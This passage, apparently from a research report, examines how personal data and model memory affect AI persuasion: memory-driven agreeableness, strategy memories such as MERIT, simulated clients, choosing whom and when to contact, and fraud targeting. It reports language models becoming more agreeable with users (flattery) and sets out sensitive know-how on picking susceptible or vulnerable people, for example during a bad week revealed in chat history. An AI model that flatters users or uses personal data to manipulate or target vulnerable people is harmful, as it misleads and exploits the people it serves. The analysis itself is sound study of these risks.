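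Stored profiles can also make a model more agreeable. MIT researchers collected two weeks of people's real conversations with a language model and found that a condensed user profile in the model's memory had the largest effect on agreeableness (*Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*). A model that agrees with its user may strengthen the user's opinion, but it is of little use to someone who wants to change it.

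In the tests of simulated individuals, a model given 500 of a person's answers predicted their responses to new kinds of questions only slightly better than it did with demographic facts. This suggests it would also struggle to predict which argument will persuade that person. The model did better when the data were closely related to the question, so years of conversations about money might help someone sell an investment but do little to change a vote.

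Records of earlier attempts to persuade the same person could be more useful than traits, because past behaviour tends to predict later behaviour better. *MERIT* (2026) describes a memory of this kind for insurance conversations. It stores how well each strategy, such as a logical or an emotional appeal, has worked on a particular persona, and how the negotiations went. It also retrieves the eight most relevant lessons from earlier conversations.

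Learning what works on one person can be slow, though. Suppose emotional appeals succeed with her 12% of the time and logical ones 8% of the time. The system would need to try each kind nearly 900 times to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Unless the difference is much larger, the system has to rely mostly on what worked on others like her.

Developers can run many persuasion attempts on simulated clients. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models this way, giving the clients profiles drawn from dialogue histories. But simulated people have so far varied too little, so a strategy that works on them may fail on the people they represent.

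A long history might also build trust. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) concerns persuasion between strangers but notes that existing relationships can make messages unusually effective. But in the DeepMind experiment, people felt closer to the chatbot over the five days whether or not it had any information about them, so at least some of this benefit doesn't depend on personal data.

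None of these experiments compared a model given years of a real person's records with the same model without them. For political conversations, the best available estimate of the persuasive gain from personal data is 0.43 points, based on a modest amount of data. Even if richer records made that gain five times as large, it would not exceed the gain from telling the model to use facts.

### Choosing whom to contact, and when

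Even if everyone receives the same message, personal data can help a persuader decide whom to contact. In the British experiments, conversations shifted opinions by 9.4 points on average, but by 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed, who had more room to move than those who already agreed.

Suppose that half of a population disagrees with a policy. The average of 9.4 then implies that those who agree shift by only 3.6 points. If a campaign uses digital footprints to pick people who disagree, and 80% of those it contacts really do, the average shift is

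0.8 × 15.2 + 0.2 × 3.6 ≈ 12.9 points

Selecting people in this way adds 3.5 points per conversation, about eight times as much as tailoring. But a larger shift doesn't necessarily win more votes. Someone who moves from 10 to 25 on a 100-point scale still opposes the policy, so a campaign may prefer to target people near the middle.

A campaign may also want to contact its supporters. In *A method for evaluating cognitively informed micro-targeted campaign strategies*, Madsen and Pilditch (2018) simulated elections in which campaigns benefited from targeting voters who already viewed the candidate favourably. The electorate was artificial, but the result fits a campaign that needs its supporters to turn out.

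Predicting who will buy is different from predicting whom a message will persuade. Suppose Nora has a 90% chance of buying a product without an advertisement and a 91% chance with one, while Tom's chance rises from 5% to 15%. A model that predicts purchases would choose Nora, but advertising to people like Tom would produce ten times as many extra sales as advertising to the same number of people like Nora. To find people like Tom, a company needs data from an experiment in which it randomly chose whom to contact.

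Some people may be easier to persuade regardless of the message. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* cites research that links agreeableness to a general susceptibility to persuasion. But agreeableness is hard to infer from digital footprints, so a list of susceptible people based on inferred agreeableness would include many who are not susceptible.

Timing can matter as much as the choice of person. A loan offer, however it is worded, is more likely to succeed in the week when someone tells a chatbot that the rent is overdue. Detecting a bad week from phone movements is much less reliable than reading about it in a chat history, because models have mostly failed to track changes in one person over time. *Sensed but Not Told* explores bodily signals as a more direct source, using a language model that adapts to them without the user mentioning them. The other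 experiments fixed the time of contact in advance, so they can't show how much a persuader would gain by choosing it.

A fraudster could use the same methods to find vulnerable people. Suppose 1% of 100,000 people would fall for an investment scam, and a model flags 70% of them and 10% of everyone else. It would flag 700 potential victims and 9,900 others, so only about 7% of the people flagged would fall for the scam. But the fraudster could contact just those 10,600 people and reach 70% of the potential victims with about a tenth of the effort. A ban on personalized wording would not prevent this, because the fraudster could send everyone on the list the same message.
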